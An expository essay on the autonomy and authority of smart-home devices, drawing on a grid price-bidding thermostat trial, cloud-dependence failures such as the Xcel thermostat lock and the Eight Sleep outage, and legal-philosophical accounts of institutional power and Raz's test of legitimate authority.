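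Everybody kept paying their normal electricity bill. For each home on a contract, the laboratory put money into an account, deducted what the home's electricity would have cost under that contract, and paid out the remainder every quarter. It had promised an average of $150 per home.

Every five minutes a central computer ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the offers of power from cheapest to most expensive. The price at which the two lists met applied to every bidder. Lights, refrigerators and other equipment outside the project's control entered the market with a bid of $9,999 per megawatt-hour, so in practice they always ran. The homes were far apart, but the team treated them as if they shared one power line with an office building, some municipal water pumps and several generators, a few of them simulated. This let the team set the imaginary line's capacity, at 1,500 kilowatts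 in summer, 500 in autumn and 750 in winter.

The market kept the load on the line within its limit all year except for one five-minute interval, when it was 20 kilowatts over. The team estimated that total demand at the peak was up to 20 per cent lower in autumn, and about 5 per cent lower in winter, than it would otherwise have been. The power flowing through the line fell by more, an average of 30 per cent in autumn and 19 per cent in winter, because local generators supplied part of the demand. PNNL later summarised the result as a reduction of 15 per cent over the year, and of up to 50 per cent for as long as three days.

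These figures do not isolate the thermostats' effect. The bidding homes had about 75 kilowatts of load that the project could adjust, compared with 150 for the pumps and 170 for the buildings that could switch to diesel generators. The team also had to estimate what would have happened without the market, using each device's bid to work out whether it would have run at the average price. But a room that has already waited an hour for heat is colder than it would have been without the market, so the thermostat's bid doesn't quite show whether the heating would have run.

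The bids worked less well when everyone needed heat at once. During a week of severe weather in December, few rooms were warm enough to delay heating, and demand stayed much closer to the level the team expected without a market. When the team raised the line's capacity that Friday, demand exceeded that level for nearly half a day.

Time-of-use homes are a useful comparison because their thermostats followed an if-then rule, switching to a lower temperature chosen by the owner during peak hours. From April to December these homes averaged 39 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 47 in both the real-time and the control homes. The estimated savings were similar, at 30 per cent for time-of-use and 27 per cent for real-time. People had partly chosen their own contracts, so some of the difference in consumption may come from the kind of household that preferred each one.

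The rule had its own drawbacks. All the time-of-use homes changed their demand abruptly at the same moment, and on autumn weekends, when people got up later, the fixed hours may have made the peak worse. The bidding thermostats responded to the price instead of the time of day. They moved some consumption to cheaper hours even when the line had spare capacity, and considerably more when capacity was short. A simple rule therefore worked about as well as bidding for the household, but the electricity company had more to gain from bidding.

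The water heaters could not bid because they had no sensor for water temperature. Instead, whenever the price rose above average, the program switched heaters off at random, with a probability that increased with the price and with the aggressiveness of the owner's setting. When the price was one standard deviation above average, a heater on the middle setting had a 34 per cent chance of being switched off. The program could therefore cut the power just as somebody finished a bath and the tank was cold. After an early fault in the heater controls, several owners turned the price response off, and they did not try the more aggressive settings again once engineers had fixed the fault.

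Two-thirds of the recorded thermostat settings were balanced, but this is hard to interpret because every thermostat in the real-time group started on a balanced setting. Some owners may have wanted that trade-off, while others may never have looked at the setting. Where an owner left it alone, the laboratory's engineers had in effect decided how much heat the household would give up to save money.

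PNNL's *AEP gridSMART Demonstration Project* describes a later household trial with the company American Electric Power that also used five-minute prices and an auction. PNNL's simulations put bills about 4 per cent below what the same households would have paid on the standard tariff without responding to prices. Only 4 per cent of customers overrode their thermostat during two-hour periods when the network was congested. Most customers apparently tolerated the automatic settings for that long, though some may not have overridden them because they were out.

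### A language model that calls device functions

So far, the occupant has had to express a wish as a temperature, a schedule or a setting from a list. A language model can start from ordinary speech, such as "My mother's arriving at seven and she feels the cold," even though the sentence gives no temperature and no rule covers the mother's visit.

A program sends the model text containing the request, the current readings from the house and a list of functions, which are commands the devices accept. One function might set a target temperature for a named room from a given time. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use, such as the guest room, 22 degrees and six o'clock. An ordinary program checks that the function exists, runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then produces another call or a reply to the owner. If the guest room has no thermostat, the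 program adds the error message to the text, and the model can try something else, such as a plug-in heater.

Ko and Jin cite two research systems, Sasha (2024) and SAGE (2025), in which one central language model coordinates several devices in this way. Sasha's designers call its method "creative goal-oriented reasoning" because the system has to work out how the devices in the house could serve an aim nobody has spelled out. Ko and Jin also mention the "thoughtful things" project, which puts a small language model in the object itself, so that a single lamp or thermostat can interpret what its user wants and explain what it did. A central model can use the heater and the blinds together, which a model inside the thermostat can't easily do because it has little information about other devices.

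The language model can draw on what people have written about guests, cold rooms and elderly relatives, whereas an engineer using any of the other approaches would have had to anticipate the mother's visit. But the goal exists only as the model's interpretation of a sentence. Unless the program saves that interpretation, the thermostat will have no record tomorrow of why the guest room is at 22 degrees or when to stop heating it. The model may also interpret the same words differently on another evening, which may be one reason early users of the new Alexa found it inconsistent.

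The planner in Rahimi and colleagues' design compares each action with a description of what that action requires and changes, so any plan it returns will work if the descriptions are correct. A language model doesn't guarantee this, and may produce a plan that reads well but overlooks the two hours that the guest room takes to warm up. The checking program will catch a call to a heater that doesn't exist, but will miss a valid command to heat the wrong room. When a function returns "success", it normally means only that the thermostat accepted the new target, so the room may still be cold.

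An engineer can combine the approaches to offset some of these weaknesses. The language model could turn the owner's remark into a desired temperature, a tolerable limit and a value of k, and show her those figures. The bidding formula could then respond to the price every five minutes without using the model again, and the on-off rules could run the heat pump. The owner could check three numbers more easily than a night's worth of separate commands, but they would cover only temperature and price.

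### What a stated goal leaves out

Some of the thermostats in the Olympic Peninsula trial met their targets in ways that their owners might not have wanted. In autumn, when the imaginary line's capacity limit was tightest, the bidding thermostats used an average of 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day for heating and cooling, compared with the 12.2 that Hammerstrom and colleagues estimated they would have used if the price had stayed at its average. They had moved much of their consumption to the early morning, when electricity was cheap. An owner who chose "maximum economy" to save money may have been satisfied, but one who chose it to use less energy got a thermostat that used more. The program could not have treated these owners differently because both had picked the same option.

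Designers can add limits to protect some of what a goal leaves out. Sifakis separates conditions a system must never violate from aims it should meet as well as it can. The trial's thermostats had both, since they had to stay within a temperature range and traded off price against comfort inside it. But limits help only with problems somebody anticipated, so a device can stay within all of them and still do the wrong thing.

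An optional thermostat feature called pre-heating could warm a house up to 3°F (about 1.7°C) above the owner's set temperature when electricity was unusually cheap, which was mostly in the middle of the night. On winter nights it warmed houses past their set temperatures while people were in bed, and several of them objected. The thermostats were working correctly, heating the houses when electricity was cheapest and staying within the permitted range. But someone who turns the heating down to 18°C at bedtime usually wants a cool bedroom, even when heat is cheap.

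The laboratory advised these participants to choose a setting without pre-heating. The system already let people set a separate temperature and comfort level for the hours when they slept, so they could have had pre-heating before breakfast and none overnight. But they would have had to know that pre-heating allowed the program to exceed 18 degrees when the price was low enough.

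## Autonomy: independence from whom, and in what

The people whose bedrooms overheated could change a setting, but other households couldn't, because an electricity company had locked their thermostat or a manufacturer's server had failed. Their devices still ran without help from anyone at home, so they were autonomous in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense. But calling a device autonomous doesn't specify whom it is independent of, or in what.

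### Autonomy as a relation

Castelfranchi argues in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is relational. On his account, an agent needs resources to reach a goal. It is autonomous from another party, for that goal and a given resource, if it doesn't need that party to supply the resource. Otherwise it depends on that party. Resources include skills and information as well as physical things such as electricity.

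A thermostat that keeps a room at 19 degrees needs at least five resources, and they can come from different places.

| What the thermostat needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A temperature reading | Its own sensor |
| A decision to start or stop heating | A program on the thermostat, or one on the maker's server |
| A target temperature | The owner, or a program that has learned from the owner's habits |
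| Electricity | The electricity company |
| Repairs to its program | The maker |

A thermostat with a learned target may need nothing from its owner for months, yet need its maker's server every minute.

Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals it pursues. A car charger that must fill the battery by seven has executive autonomy over its starting time but no motivational autonomy, because it can't choose to stop at half a charge. An outsider can take over either kind of choice. If an electricity company raises a thermostat's target on a hot day, the thermostat still decides when to run the air conditioner, but it loses that choice too if the company switches the air conditioner off directly.

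Luck and d'Inverno mention a stricter view, from the AI researcher Luc Steels, that an autonomous system must form and adapt its own behaviour while it operates. On this view, most robots are merely automatic because their designers still control them, so a system must be independent of its designer to have any autonomy at all. Castelfranchi's relational account allows a finer description, in which a learning thermostat adapts its starting times without its maker's help but the maker controls the program that does the adapting.

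Another party can limit a device's independence by withholding something it needs or by changing what it does. Protecting against one can conflict with protecting against the other. Disconnecting a printer from the internet stops its maker from altering it, but the same step stops the heating if a thermostat depends on a cloud service to run.

### Where the decision happens

Suppose an owner goes abroad for a month and leaves a cloud-run thermostat in charge of the house.

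1. The sensor reads 18.4 degrees, and the thermostat sends the figure to the maker's server.
2. A program on the server compares it with a target of 19, which it has worked out from the owner's past choices.
3. The server sends back a command to start heating.
4. The thermostat closes its switch.

None of this involves the owner. But if the broadband fails after the first step, no command comes back and the house gets cold, even though the sensor, the switch and the heat pump all still work.

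Perez Hernandez and Reiff-Marganiec (2015), in *Autonomous and self controlling smart objects for the future internet*, call this the data-feeder approach, because the object only gathers data and sends it elsewhere. They criticize it for reducing the object's autonomy and letting remote services manipulate the data. Their later paper, *Towards a software framework for the autonomous internet of things*, says autonomy depends on sensing, acting and reasoning. Each is direct if the object does it itself and indirect if something else does it. The thermostat above senses and acts directly but reasons indirectly. They partly blame developers who treat all devices as equally limited, so that a capable processor does no more than a cheap one.

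The researchers propose keeping at least some reasoning on the object, even if its decisions are not the best possible, and letting remote services improve on them when available. They tested this with a prototype built from Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. The prototype had to respond when an object ran out of a supply, such as toner in a printer. One computer detected the shortage, another checked the local stock, and two others could each notify a person. The researchers ran the task four times, shutting down a different computer each time, but never the one that detected the shortage. When the stock-checker was off, the user still heard about the shortage, and when one notifier was off, the other sent the message.

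The test shows that the computers could work without one another. It is weaker evidence that they could work without the cloud, because the prototype had no cloud platform to shut down and the researchers didn't compare its decisions with those of a cloud service. They measured memory use and found that loading up to 30 very simple simulated services added only kilobytes, though the software needed a device powerful enough to run Java. They also accept that autonomy isn't worth building into something as simple as a pen.

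On 31 January 2026 the electronics company Belkin ended cloud support for many of its Wemo plugs, switches and other devices. Belkin's *Wemo Support Ending* told owners that devices set up with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling a home, would continue to work locally, while those without it would lose their smart functions. Identical plugs could therefore end up with different functions, depending on whether their owners had set up HomeKit in time. T3's *Belkin ends support for Wemo smart home devices* reported that 27 models were affected and that Belkin offered refunds for devices still under warranty.

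In The Irish Times' *Smart home becomes a harder sell* (2026), a columnist who closed a Wemo account that week acknowledges that Belkin gave plenty of warning. The columnist's car charger had already lost scheduling and remote control in November 2025, after it failed to meet British rules on the sale of smart chargers and the manufacturer decided that supporting the app was no longer commercially viable. Those rules don't apply in Ireland, where the columnist lives. The charger still works when somebody plugs in a car, but it can no longer schedule charging for when electricity is cheap or adjust it to the output of solar panels.

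### Four cases of lost control

Making decisions on the device protects them from a server failure, but the device's maker can still change its program. The cases below include both problems.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who could change it | Who stood to gain | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats in Colorado, 2022 | The occupants, then the electricity company | The electricity company, during the emergency | Everyone on the grid; the household received a payment | The electricity company; households could have declined to join |
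| HP printers, since 2016 | HP, for the choice of cartridge | HP, through updates | HP; buyers too, if the blocked cartridges were faulty | HP; owners could refuse an update beforehand |
| Eight Sleep beds, 2025 | The sleeper | Nobody using the app, during the outage | Nobody | The sleeper, by unplugging the bed |
| Car breathalysers, 2026 | A court | The court; the maker controlled calibration | Other road users | Not the driver |

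On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F (32°C), the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that one man tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). The thermostats still controlled the air conditioning, but the occupants couldn't change the target temperature.

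All 22,000 had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. They were under 2 per cent of Xcel's customers in the state, who number about 1.3 million according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo, the heat and heavy use of air conditioning, and argued that the programme makes the supply more reliable for everybody. Customers could normally override the programme's adjustments, and this was the first time in six years that they couldn't. The man in the report said he hadn't known a lock was possible, and that to him an emergency meant danger to life, such as a huge wildfire.

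HP's printers decide whether to accept an ink cartridge without consulting a server. The printer reads a chip on the cartridge and refuses to print if the chip isn't HP's. HP changes this rule over time by sending firmware updates over the internet. It tells customers that these updates can protect against security threats, but can also block "cartridges that work today". Refilled cartridges that keep an original HP chip still work. According to ChannelNews' *HP Blocks Third-Party Printer Ink With Firmware Update*, HP said it wanted to protect customers from faulty cartridges, protect its intellectual property, and reduce counterfeiting and warranty fraud.

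HP also sells ink, so the same rule protects its sales. After printers began rejecting cartridges in 2016, HP's chief operating officer admitted that the company hadn't properly explained the feature (Fortune, 2016). HP also offered an optional update that removed the block. Most HP printers can prompt the owner before installing an update. But an owner who refuses one to keep using cheap ink may also miss a security fix, since HP can put the block and the fix in the same update.

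In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, affected people's smart beds, though nobody intended it to. The fault was in the system that keeps AWS's internet addresses up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of one program were updating the same addresses. The slower copy replaced a new list with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date. That left a major database with no address. Engineers had to repair the record by hand and did so in under three hours, but related faults continued until about fourteen and a half hours after the start.

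Eight Sleep sells heated and cooled mattress covers, called Pods, that depend on AWS. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some owners were stuck with the heat on full, others couldn't lower the bed from a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers. Another customer, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), said one side of the bed had set itself to 110°F (43°C). The number of beds affected is unclear. The monitoring service Downdetector counted more than 4 million users reporting problems, but that figure covers every service that failed.

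Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company began adding a backup mode within days. During an outage, the phone app can now reach the bed over Bluetooth to change its temperature or lay it flat. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* says that automatic adjustment still stops, because the bed relies on remote computers to detect sleep phases accurately. The bed won't switch itself on at bedtime either. If the home Wi-Fi fails, backup mode starts after five minutes. But if the cloud fails, Eight Sleep's staff have to enable it, so the sleeper still depends on the company to notice the problem.

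US courts order some people to pass a breath test before their car will start. The breathalysers need periodic calibration, and a device that has missed it won't let even a sober driver start the car. On 14 March 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the servers of Intoxalock, one of the companies that supply the devices, and calibration stopped until 22 March. According to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026), this stranded thousands of drivers, out of about 150,000 customers in 46 states. One repair shop in Maine had a car park full of their vehicles for at least a week.

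A driver who could override a breathalyser would defeat its purpose, and an inaccurate sensor could let a drunk driver through, so calibration matters. But these reasons don't require every calibration to depend on one company's servers. 97X's *Intoxalock resumes calibrations, installations after cyberattack* reports that most customers could get a ten-day extension, which suggests the deadline could have included a grace period. The extension wasn't available in Maine, Massachusetts, Tennessee or Washington, or on newer devices in Pennsylvania. Drivers who couldn't get one had to take the car to a service centre, by tow truck if necessary.

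### What the buyer agreed to

Xcel's main defence was that its customers had consented. HP can make a similar defence, at least about recent buyers. Its website describes the blocking, and ChannelNews reports that Australia required HP to disclose it on packaging and at the point of sale.

Two American law professors regard this kind of continuing control as a problem in itself. Jonathan Zittrain, in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), calls products "tethered appliances" when the maker stays connected to them after the sale and can change what they do. Joshua Fairfield argues in *Owned* (2017) that buyers of such products no longer control them as owners normally would, and compares these buyers to medieval serfs, who worked land on a lord's terms.

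Their criticism fits the printers better than the thermostats. Xcel paid its customers every year for limited control, and anyone who disliked the terms could keep an ordinary thermostat. The arrangement was weak in one respect, because overrides had worked for six years and customers had good reason to expect the next one to work too. A printer buyer pays in full at the start, and HP can later reduce the range of cartridges the printer accepts. The buyer learns from the disclosure that HP has this power, but not how HP will use it in three years. The security argument doesn't justify the restriction either, because a company can repair a program without blocking cartridges, and HP's optional update in 2016 showed that the printers could work without the block.

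However, giving the buyer more control isn't always better. If every household could override its thermostat during a serious electricity shortage, the electricity company might have to cut off whole streets instead, including people who never joined the programme. The case for outside control is strongest when using the device can harm other people, as with a drunk driver's car, and weakest when the control mainly benefits the company that has it.

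Being able to control a device also doesn't give someone the right to do so. Xcel could lock the thermostats, and its customers had signed up to a programme that allowed it. The attackers who overloaded Intoxalock's servers could keep thousands of cars off the road, but nobody had given them the right to decide who could drive.

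## What authority means when a device has it

Some marketing researchers define a smart object's authority as control over other things, whether or not anyone has a right to that control.

### Authority as control

In *Relationship journeys in the internet of things*, Novak and Hoffman (2019) study how people relate to their smart objects. These relationships can resemble those between master and servant or between partners. They argue that smart objects differ from other possessions because they have degrees of agency, autonomy and authority. Dalli defines these terms in *The role of smart objects in consumption practices*. An object has agency if it can affect other things and they can affect it, autonomy if it can work on its own, and authority if it can control other things. This definition of agency is much broader than the one in computer science, since even a kettle affects the water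 in it.

Dalli, an amateur cyclist, applies the definitions to his own sport. An indoor trainer connected to a virtual race makes the pedals harder to turn when the road goes uphill, so it controls how hard the rider has to work. A bike computer that sounds an alert when the rider's heart rate passes a target leaves the rider to decide whether to slow down. A sat-nav can't turn the steering wheel either, yet Dalli writes that satellite navigation devices "hold the authority to drive human behavior". Drivers follow the directions because they expect the route to be right, and a driver who knows that a bridge is closed will ignore them. If this influence counts as control, a billboard that persuades drivers to stop for coffee has authority too.

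Control in a stricter sense isn't enough for authority either. A burglar's electronic tool can control a smart lock by making it draw its bolt, but the burglar is still trespassing. Nor is control necessary. A red traffic light can't physically stop a car, yet drivers must stop. Novak and Hoffman's notion captures how much a device can do to the things around it, which a buyer would want to know, but not whether anybody ought to go along with the device.

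### Ability, permission, power and being believed

A person or device can have at least four relationships to the lock that shut out the guest who went to buy bread.

| Relation | What it means at the door | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Being able to draw the bolt | A burglar with the right tool |
| Permission | Doing no wrong by opening the door | The guest, even without a code |
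| Institutional power | Being able to make it permissible for others to come in | The owner, even after forgetting the code |
| Being believed | Having others accept one's reports about the door | The lock, when its app shows "locked" |

An owner who phones a neighbour and asks him to feed the cat gives him permission to enter the house. A burglar can hold the door open for an accomplice but can't give her that permission. The owner has an institutional power, which is a capacity, given by a set of rules, to change others' rights or duties by performing an act. When the rules are laws, lawyers call this a legal power. Essert's *Legal Powers in Private Law* traces the subject back at least to Jeremy Bentham. Being believed is different from having such a power. If the bolt jams halfway and the app still shows "locked", the owner may believe it and board her plane without worrying, even though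 the door is open.

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot distinguish permission from power with an example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids a priest to marry a believer to a non-believer unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries a couple without this promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married under its rules. He had the power to marry them but not the permission. When he is too ill to hold a ceremony, he still has the power but lacks the ability.

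Artikis and Sergot wrote rules of this kind for software agents that trade digital goods, using a variation on the NetBill payment system. In one version, a merchant's program has the power to send any customer a price quote, and a customer who accepts the quote before it expires has a contract. To limit advertising, the merchant may send each customer only ten quotes that the customer hasn't asked for. The eleventh breaks the rule and costs the merchant a fine, but the customer can still accept it and hold the merchant to the price. After a hundred, the merchant also loses the power to make quotes, so further quotes have no effect.

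In a stricter version, a merchant has the power to quote only to customers who have asked. The merchant may still send unrequested quotes, but they are harmless advertising that nobody can accept. Both versions are sensible ways to run a market, and a programmer must distinguish permission from power to write either one.

### When a message closes a sale

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a formal analysis of institutional power that much later work builds on. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, give its central formula as:

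E<sub>x</sub>A ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>x</sub>B

E<sub>x</sub>A means that agent x brings about A, and the arrow means "counts, in institution s, as". So in institution s, x's bringing about A counts as x's bringing about B. At an auction, for instance, raising a hand counts as making a bid. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard distinguish this relation from causation in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*. A raised hand can cast a shadow anywhere, but it counts as a bid only where people have adopted rules that make it one.

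Suppose an auction house is selling a clock online and lets a program run the sale. In the formula, x is the program and s is the auction house's set of rules. A is the appearance in the sale record of the message "lot 12 sold to bidder 7 for £340". B is a contract between the seller and bidder 7. Following Artikis and Sergot's method, the auction house would also write down the conditions under which the program has the power to close a sale:

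1. The program holds the role of auctioneer for this sale.
2. Lot 12 is still unsold, and it is nine o'clock or later.
3. The bid of £340 is the highest valid bid and meets the seller's minimum of £300.

If all three conditions hold when the message appears, bidder 7 owes £340 and the seller owes bidder 7 a clock. If any condition fails, the same message may still appear on every screen, but nobody has bought anything. Artikis and Sergot call the act valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The power belongs to the role, as rights and duties in institutions often do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*. If the auction house gives the role to a new program at half past eight, the old program's messages no longer create these debts, though its code hasn't changed.

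Suppose a fault makes the program close the lot at ten to nine, while bidder 4 is typing in £400. Under the conditions above there is no sale, because the program had no power to close it before nine. The auction house could instead have given the program the power to close a lot at any time, but forbidden it to close early. Then bidder 7 gets the clock, and the seller and bidder 4 have a complaint against the auction house. This arrangement lets buyers rely more on closing messages, but sellers bear more of the risk of a fault.

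Counts-as rules also have exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo point out that a raised hand may not count as a bid if the person is also scratching his head. Their logic deals with this by letting rules conflict and ranking them. A conclusion that isn't already certain stands if some applicable rule supports it, nothing proves the opposite outright, and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule in its favour. The auction house might have these two:

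- r1: a closing message counts as a sale.
- r2: a closing message doesn't count as a sale if the seller secretly placed the winning bid.

If r2 ranks above r1, the sale stands when bidder 7 is a stranger but not when bidder 7 is the seller using a second account. In *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo prove that a computer can work out everything that follows from such rules in time proportional to their total length. The program could therefore check its own power before sending each message if it had the relevant facts, but it might have no way of knowing who owns bidder 7's account.

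### Why computer systems merge permission and power

Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, observe that computer systems generally treat lacking permission to do something as the same as lacking the power to do it. They cite the commands that grant database privileges and the settings that determine who can access a web server. A smart lock with a list of codes works the same way. Its program looks up a code, finds the entry "allow" and unlocks the door, so it treats anyone who can open the door as having permission to do so.

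That isn't always true outside the program. A cleaner the owner dismissed on Friday may still have a working code on Monday. If her code also lets her create codes for visitors, she is like the former priests Sileno and colleagues mention, who under canon law keep the power to give sacraments but may not use it. An "allow" entry in the lock's list also contains only a code and perhaps a time of day, whereas legal rules usually specify who qualifies for a power, how that person must exercise it, and which rights and duties it can change.

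A system that checks each step in advance can also miss a breach that consists of many steps. Sileno and colleagues have digital markets in mind, where a fraud can consist of transactions that each pass the checks. Similarly, a tenant could issue thirty one-hour codes to strangers for a party that the lease forbids. The lock would accept every code, and the landlord would discover the breach only by reading the log afterwards.

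Sileno and colleagues also try to explain why institutions create powers at all. They treat an institution as an agent with desires and write rules for what it should want as a means to its ends. Under one rule, if the institution wants a condition that nobody can bring about, it should want any action that would give someone a way to do so. They extend this rule to conditions the institution merely doesn't object to, such as a free person's marriage. When they gave their program a case with a person who was free to marry or not and an authority that could create the power to marry, the program derived that the authority should create it.

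The same reasoning would have identified the household's mistake on the evening the guest went out. The guest was free to come in but had no way to, and the owner could have fixed this by issuing a code. But the program isn't ready for such work, because an owner would expect a lock at least to tell people apart. When Sileno and colleagues added someone else who could force the marriage, the program rightly forbade that person to act, but it also forbade the person who was getting married, because it couldn't distinguish between the two.

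### Raz's test of legitimate authority

A set of rules can give a device institutional power without giving anybody a good reason to comply. A criminal gang could adopt a rule that any shopkeeper named by its app owes £500 by Friday. Under the gang's rules, the app's message would create a debt. The shopkeeper would have reason to be afraid, but no duty to pay.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of legitimate authority, the "normal justification thesis", in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). It holds that the usual way to establish one party's authority over another is to show that the other would do better by accepting the first party's directives as binding. Doing better means conforming more closely to the reasons that already apply to them than they would by acting on those reasons directly.

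The 5-kilowatt limit on the household's power is an example. The owner already has a reason not to overload the lines she shares with her neighbours, but she can't act on it well by herself because she doesn't know how much electricity they are using. Suppose that households left to their own judgement would overload the lines on four winter evenings in ten, and households that kept to the limit would do so on only one. By Raz's test, the limit has a good claim to bind her, even on an evening when she would rather charge the car. A limit that served only to raise the electricity company's profits would have no such claim.

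Raz adds that a directive should rest on the reasons that already apply to the people it is for, and that it replaces those reasons when those people decide what to do. His example is two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute on its merits. If they weigh the merits again alongside the arbitrator's decision, they count the merits twice and defeat the purpose of asking. He later added the condition that the matter be one where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Under this condition, a program might have no authority to choose people's friends even if it would choose more wisely than they do.

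On this account, authority varies with the person and the subject. A heating engineer might have good reason to reject a thermostat's advice that her neighbours would do well to follow. The test also doesn't directly require the source of the directives to have a mind. If a program calculated the 5-kilowatt limit as well as an employee would, the owner would conform to her reasons just as closely by keeping to it.

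### What a smoke alarm can settle

People also defer to others about what to believe. Dalli quotes a cyclists' saying about Strava, an app that records rides: "If it isn't on Strava, it doesn't exist, right?" A rider's friends may refuse to believe a ride happened if the app has no record of it. The app has authority over what they believe, at least in practice, but that authority doesn't oblige anyone to ride.

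A smoke alarm seems to have authority over both belief and action. When one goes off at night, the sleeper has a reason to believe there is smoke in the house and a reason to get out. We can separate the two by asking what she should do if she knows there is no fire. If her son has burnt some toast, she can stay in bed, because the alarm gave her a reason to leave only as evidence of a fire. During a fire drill at her office, she also knows there is no fire, but she must leave anyway because her employer has a rule that everyone leaves when the alarm sounds. In the drill, the alarm determines what she must do without giving her any reason to believe there is a fire.

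Even at home, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than people might suppose. Imagine that in 10,000 nights, or about 27 years, a house has one fire, which sets off the alarm, and 20 false alarms. Only one alarm in 21 signals a fire, so a sleeper who hears it should think a fire about 5 per cent likely. She should still get out, because a few cold minutes on the pavement are much better than a one-in-twenty risk of being trapped. She can decide this from the probability and her wish to stay alive, without anyone telling her to leave.

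Raz's test complicates the case at home. People who have just woken up judge badly, and someone who investigates every alarm may lose the minutes she needs to escape, so she would probably conform better to her reasons by treating "leave whenever it sounds" as binding. But that directive comes from the fire service, or from a rule she has adopted for herself, and the alarm only signals when to apply it.

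### The argument that no device can hold authority

Perhaps there is always a person's authority behind a device's in this way. A general argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. To have authority over others' actions is to be able to change what they ought to do by issuing directives.
2. Only a being that can answer for its directives can do this.
3. A device cannot answer for anything.
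4. Therefore a device has no authority over anyone's actions, and can only pass on someone else's.

The first premise needs the words "by issuing directives" because things without authority can also change what people ought to do. A tree that falls across a road changes what drivers ought to do, and a burglar's tool changes what the victim ought to do, since she should now call the police. With the restriction, the premise is sound. The restriction also excludes a home smoke alarm, which changes what the sleeper ought to do by giving her evidence rather than a directive.

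The second premise draws on what people normally expect of those who direct them. An employee whose manager orders her to work on Sunday can ask why, object, and complain if the order was unfair. If nobody could answer her, the order would be more like bad weather than an exercise of authority. Raz himself gives the premise some support in "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985), which argues that a directive can bind only if it is, or is at least presented as, somebody's view of how the people it addresses should behave. A thermostat has no such view, although a voice assistant can produce sentences that present one.

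The auction program looks like a counterexample. Its message obliges bidder 7 to pay £340, and Jones and Sergot's formula doesn't require x to understand or defend the sale. Artikis and Sergot's rules don't refer to the agents' internal workings, because nobody can inspect those in an open market. The message creates an obligation because the seller and the bidders accepted the auction house's rules. An institutional power therefore requires rules and people who accept them, but it doesn't require its holder to have a mind.

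A defender of the argument can reply that this makes power too easy to acquire. Two cricket captains can agree to use a coin toss to settle who chooses whether to bat first, but nobody thinks the coin has authority over them. In Artikis and Sergot's market, even a missed deadline changes a customer's obligations and brings a penalty, though no agent acts at that moment. Rules can attach consequences to any event, so a device doesn't have authority merely because it triggers a consequence.

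The comparison with a coin works for a program that only announces the highest bid at nine o'clock, but less well for one that rejects bids it classes as fraudulent or keeps a lot open while bidding is brisk. Two such programs could run the same sale under the same rules and sell the clock to different people. The more the result depends on the program's own assessment, the more it resembles an official who applies rules with some discretion.

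Lawyers still have a reason to locate the power outside the program. Wesley Hohfeld, whose 1913 analysis of legal relations is still a standard starting point, defined a legal power in terms of facts under the control of human beings. The auction house chose to use the program and can switch it off, so by Hohfeld's definition the power belongs to the auction house. This is partly a choice of words, but it usefully directs complaints to somebody who can act on them.

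The second premise is also too strict about who must answer. Statutes bind people long after the legislators who voted for them have died. It seems enough that some person or body can answer for the directive now, as a parliament can for old laws. If the premise requires only that, the auction program can satisfy it, because the auction house can answer for the sale.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what counts as answering. A device can store the readings behind a decision, and a language model can produce a justification on request, though it may not match how the model reached its answer. Software agents can also be fined. In Artikis and Sergot's market, the fine for a forbidden quote comes out of the merchant's account. But the money ultimately belongs to whoever runs the merchant's program, and the program doesn't care about losing it. Hildebrandt likewise treats machine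 agency as different in kind from human agency. A household device today can't compensate anyone or care about a complaint, so the premise is true for the person complaining, whoever is legally liable.

Still, it goes too far to conclude that a device can only pass on someone else's authority. A priest's power to marry people comes from his church, and a hotel receptionist's power to assign rooms comes from the hotel, but both have authority. They differ from a messenger, whose sender has already decided the message. The auction house hadn't decided that bidder 7 would get the clock, and may never have heard of bidder 7, so its program did more than deliver a message. It exercised a power that the auction house had granted, and the auction house has to answer for the result.

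The household's door lock, by contrast, had no authority over the guest. It kept the guest out, but the owner had invited the guest to stay for the week. The maker's PIN rule restricted how people could open the door by voice, and did not withdraw that invitation. If the guest had climbed in through an open window, they would not have disobeyed anybody. In a hotel whose rules end a guest's stay when their code expires, a guest who climbed in after that would be trespassing.

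## Authority to communicate: speaking for someone

When the guest called through the letterbox, the voice assistant sent the lock a request to open the door. The guest had asked for this, but the message came from a device the owner had installed. The lock's program has to establish whose request it is before it can decide whether to unlock the door.

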